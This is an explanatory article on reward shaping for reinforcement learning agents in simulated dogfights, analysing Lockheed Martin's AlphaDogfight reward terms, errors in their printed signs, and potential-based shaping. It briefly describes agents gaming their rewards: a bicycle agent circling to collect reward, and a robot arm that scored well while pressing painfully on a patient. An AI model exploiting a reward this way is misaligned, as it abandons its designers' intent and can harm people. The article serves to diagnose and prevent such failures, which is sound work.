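# Reward shaping with expert knowledge for combat behaviours in reinforcement learning agents

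## Reinforcement learning, simulated dogfights and the problem of rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Reward shaping means adding terms to the task's own reward to guide that learning. Designers of simulated combat aircraft use it to give agents some of what fighter pilots know, such as the value of a position behind the opponent or the danger of flying too low. The added terms can make a hard task learnable, but they also change what earns reward, so an agent may learn to fight in ways its designers neither wanted nor foresaw.

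Lockheed Martin's entry to the AlphaDogfight Trials is a well-documented example. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored this competition in simulated dogfighting (close-range combat between fighter aircraft) in 2019 and 2020. The agent's developers published its reward equations and test results in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023).

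### Policy, reward and return

At each step of a simulation the agent observes the situation, for instance its own height and speed and the opponent's position, and then acts. The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. In most recent air combat research the policy is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's numerical weights. After each action a formula, the reward function, gives the agent a number. Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (here, one complete fight), with later rewards multiplied down by a discount factor γ just below 1:

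return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Changing γ can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a fight lasts four steps. The agent can take a poor shot immediately, worth 1 point, and get nothing afterwards, or it can spend three steps moving into position and take a better shot on the fourth, worth 2 points. With γ = 0.9, the quick shot has a return of 1 and the later shot has a return of 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so training favours waiting. With γ = 0.7, the later shot has a return of only about 0.69, so training favours the quick shot.

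Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. The policies that fly their aircraft act 50 times per simulated second, so a reward one second away is discounted to about 61% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away to less than 1%. A victory a minute away adds practically nothing to the return, so an agent with these settings needs some reward that arrives within a few seconds of the action that led to it.

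### The AlphaDogfight simulation

DARPA set up the trials to reduce the risk of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which was to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), a paper by APL staff, describes both. Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. They flew against opponents written by APL in November 2019 and January 2020, and against each other in a scrimmage in May 2020.

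The final event ran from August 18 to 20, 2020. On the first day the teams fought APL's agents again, and on the second they played a round robin, with up to 20 fights per pairing and starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. The four best teams then fought a knockout round, with 20 fights per match from neutral starts. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 to 2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the last match. Heron's agent also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, mostly with quick gun attacks as the two aircraft met. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

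Each fight is between two simulated F-16s. JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics program, calculates how the aircraft respond, and the agent uses the same basic controls as a pilot: aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The agent receives the position, velocity, attitude and health of both aircraft fifty times a second, without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information as one of the contest's unrealistic features.

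Neither aircraft actually fires anything. An agent does damage whenever its opponent is inside a cone that extends from the agent's nose, two degrees across and reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope and colleagues call this a gun snap. At a distance of d feet within those limits, the damage per second is

(3000 − d) / 2500

and outside them it is zero. At 500 feet the opponent therefore loses health at a rate of 1 per second, at 1,750 feet at half that rate, and at 2,900 feet at only 0.04. A fight ends when one aircraft's health reaches zero or after 300 seconds, in which case it is a draw. There is also a hard deck at 1,000 feet: an aircraft that goes below it loses. An agent can thus win without a single gun snap if its opponent flies too low.

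Two angles describe where the aircraft are in relation to each other. The track angle is the angle between a line straight out of the agent's nose and a line from the agent to the opponent. When it is zero, the agent is pointing directly at the opponent. The adverse angle is the angle between a line straight back from the opponent's tail and a line from the opponent to the agent. When it is zero, the agent is directly behind the opponent, and when it is 180 degrees, the agent is directly in front.

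| Situation | Track angle | Adverse angle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behind the opponent, pointing at it | 0° | 0° |
| Aircraft nose to nose | 0° | 180° |
| Aircraft tail to tail, flying apart | 180° | 0° |
| Opponent behind the agent, pointing at it | 180° | 180° |

The agent's own damage score depends on its distance from the opponent and on a track angle close to zero. The adverse angle does not affect this score, so a head-on hit counts as much as a hit from behind at the same range. Pilots value the position behind an opponent because the opponent cannot shoot back at them there. The damage formula reflects that preference only indirectly, through the damage the agent avoids taking.

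### Why the contest's own reward is too rare

The environment rewards only damage dealt, not smooth flying or getting closer to the opponent. Pope and colleagues point out that an agent may never receive such a sparse reward, in which case it never learns the task.

The two-degree cone is about 17 feet wide at 500 feet and about 105 feet wide at 3,000. If an aircraft's nose pointed in a random direction, the opponent would lie inside the cone about once in 13,000 tries, and it would still have to be within range. Real fights are not this random, since some start with one aircraft already behind the other. But an untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random, and an F-16 flown like that is much more likely to hit the hard deck than to hold its nose on a turning target.

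The bigger difficulty is that nearly all failures receive the same reward. An agent that dives straight into the deck deals no damage and receives zero. So does an agent that turns well, closes to 1,500 feet and misses the cone by three degrees, although a pilot would say it had nearly succeeded. The learning algorithm works by comparing rewards, so it cannot rank one action above another while every reward is zero.

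Reward shaping lets the agent compare manoeuvres before it can score hits. Suppose the designers add a penalty at every step equal to the track angle divided by 180. The agent receives −0.5 per step when the opponent is off its wingtip, at 90 degrees, and −0.25 if it turns until the angle is 45 degrees. Every degree of turn towards the opponent raises the reward at once, long before the first gun snap, so the agent can improve in small stages until it starts to score hits. Lockheed Martin's designers used a penalty of this general kind, along with terms for such things as closing speed, height and exposure to the opponent's gun.

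The designers used shaping both to reduce the number of simulated flights needed and to encode expert knowledge, training separate policies with distinct behaviours, for example one that seeks position and others that seek shots. Used this way, shaping adds a style of fighting that the contest's rules don't specify, as well as helping an agent find an existing reward. The designers then have to check whether that style also wins fights, using the task score, meaning the wins and losses they care about.

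DeMay and colleagues at APL warn that shaped rewards are prone to encouraging behaviour that is "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game", and that they can keep an agent from finding the best policy because the developer has prescribed part of the solution. For their strongest agents, they relied on a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and approaches the real one as the agent's win rate improves. They think a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. A curriculum also needs expert judgement, though, because someone has to decide what makes a dogfight easier.

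### How programmers wrote combat behaviour before

Air forces train pilots against simulated opponents, which existed long before any were built with machine learning. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the three stages of the traditional way to build them. Developers first interview subject matter experts, usually pilots. They then turn the answers into a conceptual model of how a pilot decides, and finally program the model as a set of rules. A typical rule might make the aircraft jink if a pursuing enemy is close.

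Several of APL's practice opponents were of this sort. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. More capable ones followed one of a few hand-tuned commands, depending on the target's distance and angle. For instance, if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off, the opponent flew directly at it at maximum speed. More advanced scripted opponents were finite-state machines, programs that detect which phase a fight is in and switch to the matching response. One that detected an aircraft closing from behind could cut its speed sharply to make the pursuer overshoot. APL meant its best-known scripted agent, "BUD FSM", to represent a novice pilot, and used reinforcement learning to represent an expert.

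An instructor can read rules and predict what the aircraft will do, and pilots in one survey that Gorton and colleagues cite considered deterministic opponents essential for basic training. Rules work less well for more advanced exercises. They are laborious to write, and knowledge gets lost between the interview, the model and the code. The resulting opponents are predictable and often unrealistic, so instructors steer many of them by hand to give trainees a useful fight.

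Learning from simulated experience promised to be faster and to scale better. It could also produce tactics that no expert had thought to describe, which appeals to people who develop tactics but less to an instructor who needs an opponent to follow doctrine. The success of game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo probably also encouraged its use. About three-quarters of the 24 groups of studies in the survey represent behaviour with neural networks. The drawback is that the basis for a network's action is implicit in its weights, so nobody can simply read it.

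Reward shaping brings the expert back into this process at a different point. A pilot's advice becomes a numerical reward attached to situations, rather than a rule for what to do in them, and the agent learns which actions lead to those situations. Some of the advice can still be lost in translation, as it could with rules. A mistake in a rule is visible in the script, but a mistake in a reward may only appear after weeks of training.

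### Learned agents in the air in 2026

Agents now fly real fighters as well as simulated ones. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Sensors matter much more at that distance than they did in the AlphaDogfight simulation.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Earlier flights had used the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft based on the F-16. The new tests used a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement does not describe how the developers trained the agent or what reward they used.

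The X-62A has moved on to live sensor data. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets during eight flights in April 2026, which the US Air Force made public on August 4. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target aircraft as a T-38, a jet trainer. The agents located their targets with an infrared sensor pod, whereas the AlphaDogfight agents received the opponent's exact position 50 times a second.

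More is public about training in Sweden, where the manufacturer Saab has tested agents on its Gripen E fighter. The first to become known was the defence company Helsing's Centaur, which flew in May 2025 under Project Beyond. In *Project Beyond*, Saab's head of advanced programmes, Nilsson (2025), said one goal of the project was to find out whether an agent trained with reinforcement learning could beat a human beyond visual range "for real". In November 2026 it emerged that Saab had also been flying its own agents for around two years. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab's training programme covers reinforcement learning agents and large language models, and can combine the two. Nilsson considers the agents ready for operational use once the Swedish customer can absorb them.

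Saab trains these agents in simulation over millions of flight hours. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes them as learning "through continuous evaluation of their actions against defined objectives". That description would fit almost any reward function, and the article does not list the objectives or explain how Saab weighs them against each other. New computing capacity will allow far more simulated flights, which should make rare rewards less of an obstacle, but Saab will still have to decide which objectives to reward.

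## Writing a behaviour as reward terms

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin published their agent's objectives and the weight given to each, which show in detail how a pilot's advice becomes a reward. They trained three policies. The Control Zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there. The Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter try to get gun snaps from any direction, including head-on, and differ in how much a close shot is worth compared with a distant one. All three observe the same quantities and use neural networks of the same size, but they have different reward functions and start their training fights from different positions.

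Each reward function is a sum of reward terms, and the agent receives the total at every step. Small terms therefore add up over time. With the team's discount factor, a reward of +1 per step gives a return of about 100.

### The pilots' control zone

Pilots had already defined the position that the Control Zone policy seeks. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV & IUT ACMFP-02* (1998), a training text, describes the control zone as a cone behind the enemy aircraft. The cone begins about 2,000 feet back, where it extends 20 degrees to either side of the enemy's flight path, and widens to 40 degrees to either side at 4,000 feet. A pursuer inside the cone can shoot, and the enemy stays predictable because it has no opportunity to reverse its turn.

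Pope and colleagues give the cone as 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000, half as wide as in the other definition. They cite a different Navy manual, from 2018, so the definition may have changed, or someone may have left out a "plus or minus". The difference doesn't affect the agent, because its reward function uses neither cone.

The reward function combines the track angle, the adverse angle, the distance, the height above the ground and the closure rate (how fast the gap between the aircraft shrinks). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same agent, credits retired fighter pilots with the knowledge behind this design. To turn that knowledge into formulas, the team had to decide when an aircraft no longer counts as behind its opponent, how close is too close, and how much weight to give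 each fault relative to the others.

### Soft thresholds

A programmer could write the advice not to fly too low as a hard rule, with a reward of −4 below 1,300 feet and zero above. An agent descending through 1,350 feet would then receive the same reward as one cruising at 10,000 feet, so it would get no warning until it fell below 1,300 feet.

Pope and colleagues soften nearly every threshold with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

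S(x, α, x₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

Here x is the quantity of interest, such as height, and the midpoint x₀ is the threshold, where the curve passes through one half. The growth rate α sets the steepness. Nearly all of the change happens within 4/α of the midpoint, so the curve gets closer to a step function as α increases.

The hard deck term shows it at work, with h as the height in feet:

hard deck = −4 × [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1300)]

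| Height | Reward from the hard deck term |
|---|---|
| 1,400 ft | −0.03 |
| 1,350 ft | −0.30 |
| 1,300 ft | −2.00 |
| 1,250 ft | −3.70 |
| 1,200 ft | −3.97 |

The penalty is almost at full strength at 1,200 feet, which leaves the agent some room to recover before it reaches the contest's real limit of 1,000 feet.

Logistic functions can also be used to combine conditions. S is near 1 above a threshold, and 1 − S is near 1 below it. The product of two such factors is large only when both conditions hold, so multiplication works like the word "and". Once the factors have names, several of the team's formulas can be read almost as sentences.

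### The reward terms

In what follows, θ is the track angle divided by 180 and φ is the adverse angle divided by 180, so both run from 0 to 1. The distance between the aircraft, in feet, is d. A factor B measures how far the agent is behind the opponent:

B = 1 − S(φ, 18, ½)

B is close to 1 when the agent is well behind the opponent's wings, 0.5 when it is level with them, and close to 0 when it is ahead.

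**Relative position.** This term carries most of the idea of the control zone. Pope and colleagues print it in a longer form that is algebraically the same as

relative position = B × (1 − θ) − (1 − B)

An agent directly behind its opponent and pointing at it receives a reward of about +1. If it is behind but points 90 degrees away, it receives about +0.5. If it is well ahead of the opponent, it receives about −1 whichever way it points.

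The formula is harsher than the penalty described in the paper, which is for letting the opponent reach the ideal position, behind the agent and pointing at it. Under the formula, the agent loses a full point whenever it is in front of its opponent, so a head-on pass is penalised as heavily as having the opponent on its tail.

The formula is also much less precise than the pilots' cone. With its nose on the target, the agent receives 0.998 at 20 degrees off the opponent's tail, 0.987 at 40 degrees and 0.9 at 60 degrees. The reward is nearly the same almost anywhere behind the opponent, so other terms have to bring the agent to the centre. The curve is just as flat in front of the opponent, so this term barely indicates which way an agent in trouble should turn.

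**Track angle.** The two shooter policies have a simpler term in place of relative position:

track angle = −θ^λ, with λ = 4/9

This term depends only on where the agent points, so an approach from the front is as good as one from behind. The exponent makes the loss change fastest over the last few degrees. An agent loses 1 point per step when it points 180 degrees away, 0.73 at 90 degrees, 0.28 at 10 degrees and 0.10 at 1 degree. With an exponent of 1, the loss at 1 degree would be less than 0.01. The steep change near zero suits a gun whose cone extends only one degree to each side of the nose.

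**Closure.** A pursuer that is far behind should catch up, but one that is already near should not rush past. With v as the closing speed in feet per second, the intended term is

closure = (v / 500) × B × S(d, 1/500, 2900)

An agent behind its opponent and closing at 300 feet per second gains 0.54 in reward per step at 4,000 feet but only 0.03 at 1,500 feet.

The **gun snap by the agent** term resembles the contest's own damage score. It multiplies a weight by a pointing factor and a range factor. The pointing factor is so steep (α is 100,000) that it is effectively a switch at one degree, the edge of the contest's cone. The range factor is close to 1 between about 1,200 and 2,700 feet and falls to one half at 1,000 and 2,900 feet.

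The contest's damage score is highest for the closest hits, but the shaped reward for a hit at 800 feet is only about 2% of the full weight. None of the three policies therefore gains much reward from shooting at the distances where the gun does the most damage.

**Gun snap by the opponent.** The matching penalty covers a larger region. It reaches half strength when the agent is two degrees from the line of the opponent's nose, twice the angle at which damage begins, and applies from about 400 to about 4,100 feet. The agent therefore loses reward in places where the opponent could not yet hurt it. This is a sensible way to teach caution, although a fair exchange under this reward differs from one under the contest's scoring.

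**Too close.** A pursuer that overshoots, or flies past its target, ends up in front and becomes the target itself. The intended penalty is up to −2 for an agent that is behind its opponent and within about 800 feet.

The list of equations also has a penalty term equal to the adverse angle. The team used it to train early versions of the policy selector, but none of the three behaviours includes it.

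### How the terms make three behaviours

The behaviours come from different selections of these terms and different weights. The table gives the weights with their intended signs.

| Term | Control Zone | Conservative Shooter | Aggressive Shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | +1 to −1 | none | none |
| Track angle | none | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 |
| Closure | depends on speed | none | none |
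| Gun snap by the agent | +3 | +3 | +4 when close, +2 when far |
| Gun snap by the opponent | −3 | −3 | −4 when close, −2 when far |
| Hard deck | up to −4 | up to −4 | up to −4 |
| Too close | up to −2 | none | none |

The two shooters differ only in their gun snap weights. The Conservative Shooter gets the same reward for a hit at 2,500 feet as for one at 1,500, so it learns to keep the opponent in its sights even when this does little damage. The Aggressive Shooter's weight falls steadily with distance and exceeds the Conservative Shooter's only inside 1,950 feet. On defence, the Aggressive Shooter is penalised less than the Conservative Shooter when it is in the sights of an opponent more than 2,250 feet away, so Pope and colleagues describe it as the less aggressive evader.

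Even the Aggressive Shooter weights distant shots heavily relative to the damage they do. The contest's damage rate is 20 times higher at 1,000 feet than at 2,900 feet, but the policy's weight is only twice as high.

Because the terms are added, their relative sizes determine which advice the agent follows when two pieces conflict. Suppose an agent has a perfect shot but has followed its target down to 1,150 feet. The best possible shot earns the Aggressive Shooter about 3.7 and the Conservative Shooter 3, but the hard deck term subtracts almost 4 from either, so both do better to climb. For the Control Zone policy, +3 for the shot and +1 for the position roughly cancel the hard deck penalty. The pilots' advice to "stay off the deck" and "stay behind him" doesn't include relative weights, so the designers had to choose them.

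### Watching the agents fly

The team refined its reward values over repeated training runs. Experts, whom Pope and colleagues describe as a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched a few playbacks of the trained policies and judged how they flew. The designers then adjusted the rewards and trained again until they were satisfied. They also used match results against a fixed set of opponents to guide later changes.

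The list of policies shows one of the revisions. The team trained the first Control Zone policy for a preliminary event without a too-close term, then added the term for the second policy, which also acted 50 times per second instead of 10. The article does not explain the addition, but the term penalises overshooting, which suggests that someone had seen the first policy fly past its target.

This kind of review can catch problems that don't show up in match results, such as an agent that wins by tactics no pilot would risk. But Pope and colleagues report no rating scale and no record of what changed after each viewing, so a reader can't tell which numbers came from a pilot's judgement and which came from tuning.

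People judging a behaviour by eye may agree less on whether it looks natural than on whether it succeeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which language models do much of the proposing, training with, and revising of rewards. Two of the researchers rated video clips of the resulting simulated robots. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally.

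Some failures were also hard to see. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch, and one policy that scored well pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The correlation between human ratings of completion and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks but 0.26 for humanoid robots.

The study is small, with only two raters, and concerns robots rather than aircraft, but the distinction carries over. A pilot watching a playback can see at once which aircraft is behind the other. It is much harder to see whether the nose is one or two degrees off the target, a difference that decides whether the agent scores. Judging whether an agent "flies well" is closer to judging naturalness, and a second expert might well disagree with the first.

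*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of reward functions for self-driving cars, treats trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign because changes that improve one agent's performance can have consequences nobody has examined. It advises designers to keep the true reward separate from the shaping, and to use their observations only to measure outcomes better or to adjust the shaping. Lockheed Martin's team kept wins and losses as a separate measure. Its main difficulty was that the three policies took up to a month to reach their best performance.

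### A head-on pass at 1,500 feet

The effect of a reward function is easier to judge from a single position. Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other, each with its nose pointed exactly at the other, 1,500 feet apart and well above the hard deck. The track angle is zero and the adverse angle is 180 degrees. With the signs described in the paper's text, the agent receives the following at each step.

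| Term | Control Zone | Conservative Shooter | Aggressive Shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | −1.00 | none | none |
| Track angle | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Closure | 0.00 | none | none |
| Gun snap by the agent | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.47 |
| Gun snap by the opponent | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.40 |
| Hard deck | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Too close | 0.00 | none | none |
| **Total** | **−1.00** | **0.00** | **+0.07** |

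In a head-on exchange, the Control Zone policy's rewards and penalties for hits cancel out, leaving the penalty for being in front of the opponent. Directly behind the same target, the relative-position term gives about +1, and a gun snap adds another 3 with no penalty from the opponent's gun. Being behind is therefore worth 5 points more per step if the agent has a shot, and 2 points more if its aim is slightly wide. Training pushes this policy to avoid the head-on exchange and turn for the opponent's tail.

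The agent will still shoot back when it has no better choice. Once the opponent is pointing its nose at the agent, the agent loses its +3 as soon as it turns away, but it keeps receiving the −3 until it leaves the opponent's cone. The agent therefore has to start turning early to avoid a head-on pass.

The Conservative Shooter gets a net reward of zero from a head-on pass. Zero is also the most it can get without a gun snap, by pointing straight at an out-of-range opponent. Pointing in any other direction reduces its reward. It therefore has no incentive to avoid a head-on pass and a good incentive to keep its nose on the target throughout.

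For the Aggressive Shooter, the total reward from the exchange is positive only between about 1,130 and 1,630 feet, and it never reaches +0.2. At 2,500 feet it is −0.44. Both shooters accept head-on attacks mainly because their rewards leave out the penalty for being in front. The extra weight on close shots adds little. In tests, Pope and colleagues found that the Aggressive Shooter did better from head-on starts and the Control Zone policy did better from neutral ones, where positioning mattered more.

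At 800 feet the agent's own gun snap term is almost zero, while the penalty for the opponent's gun is still at full strength. The same head-on pass now totals −3.95 for Control Zone, −2.95 for the Conservative Shooter and −3.75 for the Aggressive Shooter, even though under the contest's rules the two aircraft would be doing each other equal damage. An agent with any of these rewards has a strong incentive to break off before it gets that close. In the final against Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin's agent did break off at about 800 feet, although its developers suspected a different cause.

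### Checking the equations against the prose

The signs used so far follow the article's text. Two equations printed in the preprint have the opposite effect.

The term for the opponent's gun snap should be a penalty, and both papers describe it as one. But its equation begins with a minus sign, and the weight inside is also negative (−3 for the Control Zone policy and the Conservative Shooter, and between −2 and −4 for the Aggressive Shooter). The two signs cancel, so as printed, an agent gains up to 4 points at every step in which the opponent has the agent in its sights.

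The too-close term has its distance factor the wrong way round. The equation reads

too close = −2 × B × S(d, 1/50, 800)

The factor S(d, 1/50, 800) is near zero at 500 feet and near 1 beyond 1,000 feet, so the penalty grows with distance and the agent loses 2 points per step for following its opponent at 1,500 feet or more. Replacing the factor with 1 − S(d, 1/50, 800) gives the behaviour described in the prose. With that correction, an agent directly behind its target and pointing at it has a clear incentive to stay farther back, because its total reward is about −0.96 at 600 feet and +4 at 1,500 feet.

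The closure term has smaller problems. Pope and colleagues define the closure rate as the rate of change of the distance, which is negative when the aircraft approach each other, so taken literally the formula would penalise catching up. They presumably meant the usual pilots' convention, in which closure is positive when the gap shrinks. They also describe a penalty for when the opponent closes in from behind, but the formula doesn't include one, because the factor B, and with it the whole term, is close to zero when the opponent is behind the agent.

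The examples below show how much the two reversed equations matter. In each one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and well above the hard deck, and the closure term is left at zero.

| Position | Control Zone, as intended | Control Zone, as printed | Conservative Shooter, as intended | Conservative Shooter, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent directly behind, nose on target | +4.00 | +2.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
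| Agent directly behind, nose 10° off | +0.94 | −1.06 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Head-on, both noses on target | −1.00 | +5.00 | 0.00 | +6.00 |
| Opponent directly behind, nose on the agent | −4.00 | +2.00 | −4.00 | +2.00 |

With the intended signs, the Control Zone column ranks positions as a pilot would. As printed, it gives the highest value to a head-on exchange of fire, and the same value to having an opponent on one's tail as to being on the opponent's tail. A policy trained on the printed values would seek positions in the opponent's line of fire.

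The training code may have differed from the printed equations, since the agent's record is hard to reconcile with a policy that gained reward from the opponent's hits. But other developers learn the design from these equations. Anyone who copied them into a new simulation would train the opposite of the behaviour the article describes, and might spend weeks looking for the fault in the learning algorithm.

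### Scoring known positions before training

The designers can remedy this before training by listing a few positions that any pilot could rank, calculating the reward for each, and comparing the two rankings. The calculations for the table above take a few minutes with a calculator.

Designers should check each term separately as well as the total, because a mistake can go unnoticed if they test only one position. In the head-on pass, the reversed too-close term has no effect because the agent isn't behind the opponent. When the agent is directly behind, the reversed gun snap term has no effect because the opponent can't point at the agent. Each term should be tested in at least one position where it should be at full strength and one where it should be zero. For the too-close term, these positions are 500 and 1,500 feet behind the opponent.

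*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies the same idea to published research. People find it hard to score drives consistently but can often say easily which of two is better, so the review compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. This comparison requires no training. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total, although all nine had presumably seemed reasonable to the people who wrote them.

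Automated systems use similar checks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one called CARD, which keeps recordings from earlier rounds of training and tests whether a new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures. CARD trains with the new function only if the function passes this test, which saves computing time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of recorded behaviour. It also warns that the result can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Rankings that a pilot makes in a hurry could mislead a designer in the same way.

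The two rankings can disagree because of a deliberate design choice. Even with the correct signs, the Conservative Shooter receives 0 for a head-on exchange and −0.28 for sitting behind its opponent with its nose 10 degrees off, though most pilots would much rather be behind. The team had deliberately left out the adverse angle so that the policy would attack from all sides, and the check shows the drawback of that decision.

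The example also shows that scoring single positions is not enough, because training depends on the return. Suppose the Conservative Shooter needs half a second to bring its nose onto the target from behind and then holds it there for one second. It loses at most about 6 points while turning and then gains about 92, for a return of roughly +86. A head-on pass over the same second and a half returns about zero or less. The position behind the opponent therefore earns more over the whole manoeuvre, even though it scores lower at the first instant. Designers should also score short sequences, including an overshoot, a dive towards the deck, and a fight in which the agent could win but keeps following the opponent instead, since no term rewards the win itself.

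These checks cover only the situations that someone has thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers typically write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind and make sure it works in those, but the same reward can lead to unwanted behaviour in a new scenario. They propose that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations the designer probably never considered. Lockheed Martin's policies had no such mechanism, and their training treated the reward formulas as correct in every situation. This matters more in a dogfight than in most tasks, because a good opponent will steer the fight towards positions that the agent handles badly.

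## Checking whether the added reward changes the goal

A reward function can rank positions as a pilot would and still train an agent to pursue something other than a win. Whether that is a fault depends on why the designers added the extra reward terms. If they only want the agent to win, and added the terms because they expected it to learn too slowly without them, the terms should not change which policy is best. Other terms are meant to change the best policy, for example when a designer wants the agent to attack from behind even where a head-on attack would win just as often.

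Pope and colleagues had both aims but don't say which aim each reward term serves. The distinction matters because hints of a certain form come with a mathematical guarantee, while terms that change the behaviour have to be checked case by case.

### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a well-known failure. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could collect reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal without losing any on the way back.

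*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Every step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more points this way than by reaching the goal.

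The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each step back. The agent then loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did without the added reward, so it has no reason to shuttle back and forth.

In a dogfight, two aircraft repeatedly approach, pass and separate, sometimes for minutes. If an agent earned reward for approaching and lost none for separating, it could raise its return by repeating this cycle without ever taking a shot.

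### Potential-based shaping

The lecture slides take their title from the paper they explain, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including both aircraft's positions, speeds and health, and promising states get high potentials. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

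F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for every potential function, even a poorly chosen one.

The proof needs only the definition of the return. Take a fight that lasts three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The added rewards, discounted in the usual way, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

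The quantity γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In a fight of T steps everything in between cancels in the same way:

total added return = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose where the fight starts, so this term adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change how the policies rank. The same argument applies from any later moment in the fight. It also holds for each fight separately, so it does not depend on how the opponent flies.

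Klassen points out that because the shift is the same for mediocre policies as for the best one, a policy whose shaped return is within 5 points of the maximum is also within 5 points of the maximum on the real task. Training on a problem as hard as a dogfight rarely finds the best policy, so this result matters more in practice than the statement about best policies.

The relative-position term from the Control Zone policy, about +1 behind the opponent and −1 in front of it, has a very different effect as a potential than as an ordinary reward. Lockheed Martin used it as an ordinary reward, so an agent that gets behind its opponent and stays there earns a return of up to about 100. If the same numbers served as a potential, the agent would gain about 2 points by moving from in front of the opponent to behind it, then lose 0.01 per step while it stayed there and 1 more when the fight ended.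 Jeon, Heim and colleagues draw the same contrast for walking robots in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, where direct rewards are for being in a state and potential-based rewards are for improvement.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing further about the task, any added reward that is not of this form may lead to a worse policy. Such a reward can still be harmless, but its form alone does not guarantee this.

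### The potential at the end of a fight

The condition that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. Without it, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on how and when the fight ends, which the agent can influence. If a designer gave high potential to positions behind the opponent and kept it when the fight ended, a win from behind would earn more than a head-on win, and the designer would have accidentally changed the goal.

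A small published check shows how the omission can go unnoticed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, tests the theorem on a task with three positions and γ = 0.9. The agent can go forward twice and earn 1 point, for a return of 0.9, or stay put and lose 0.1 per step forever, for a return of −1. Going forward was the best policy with all four potential functions tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward.

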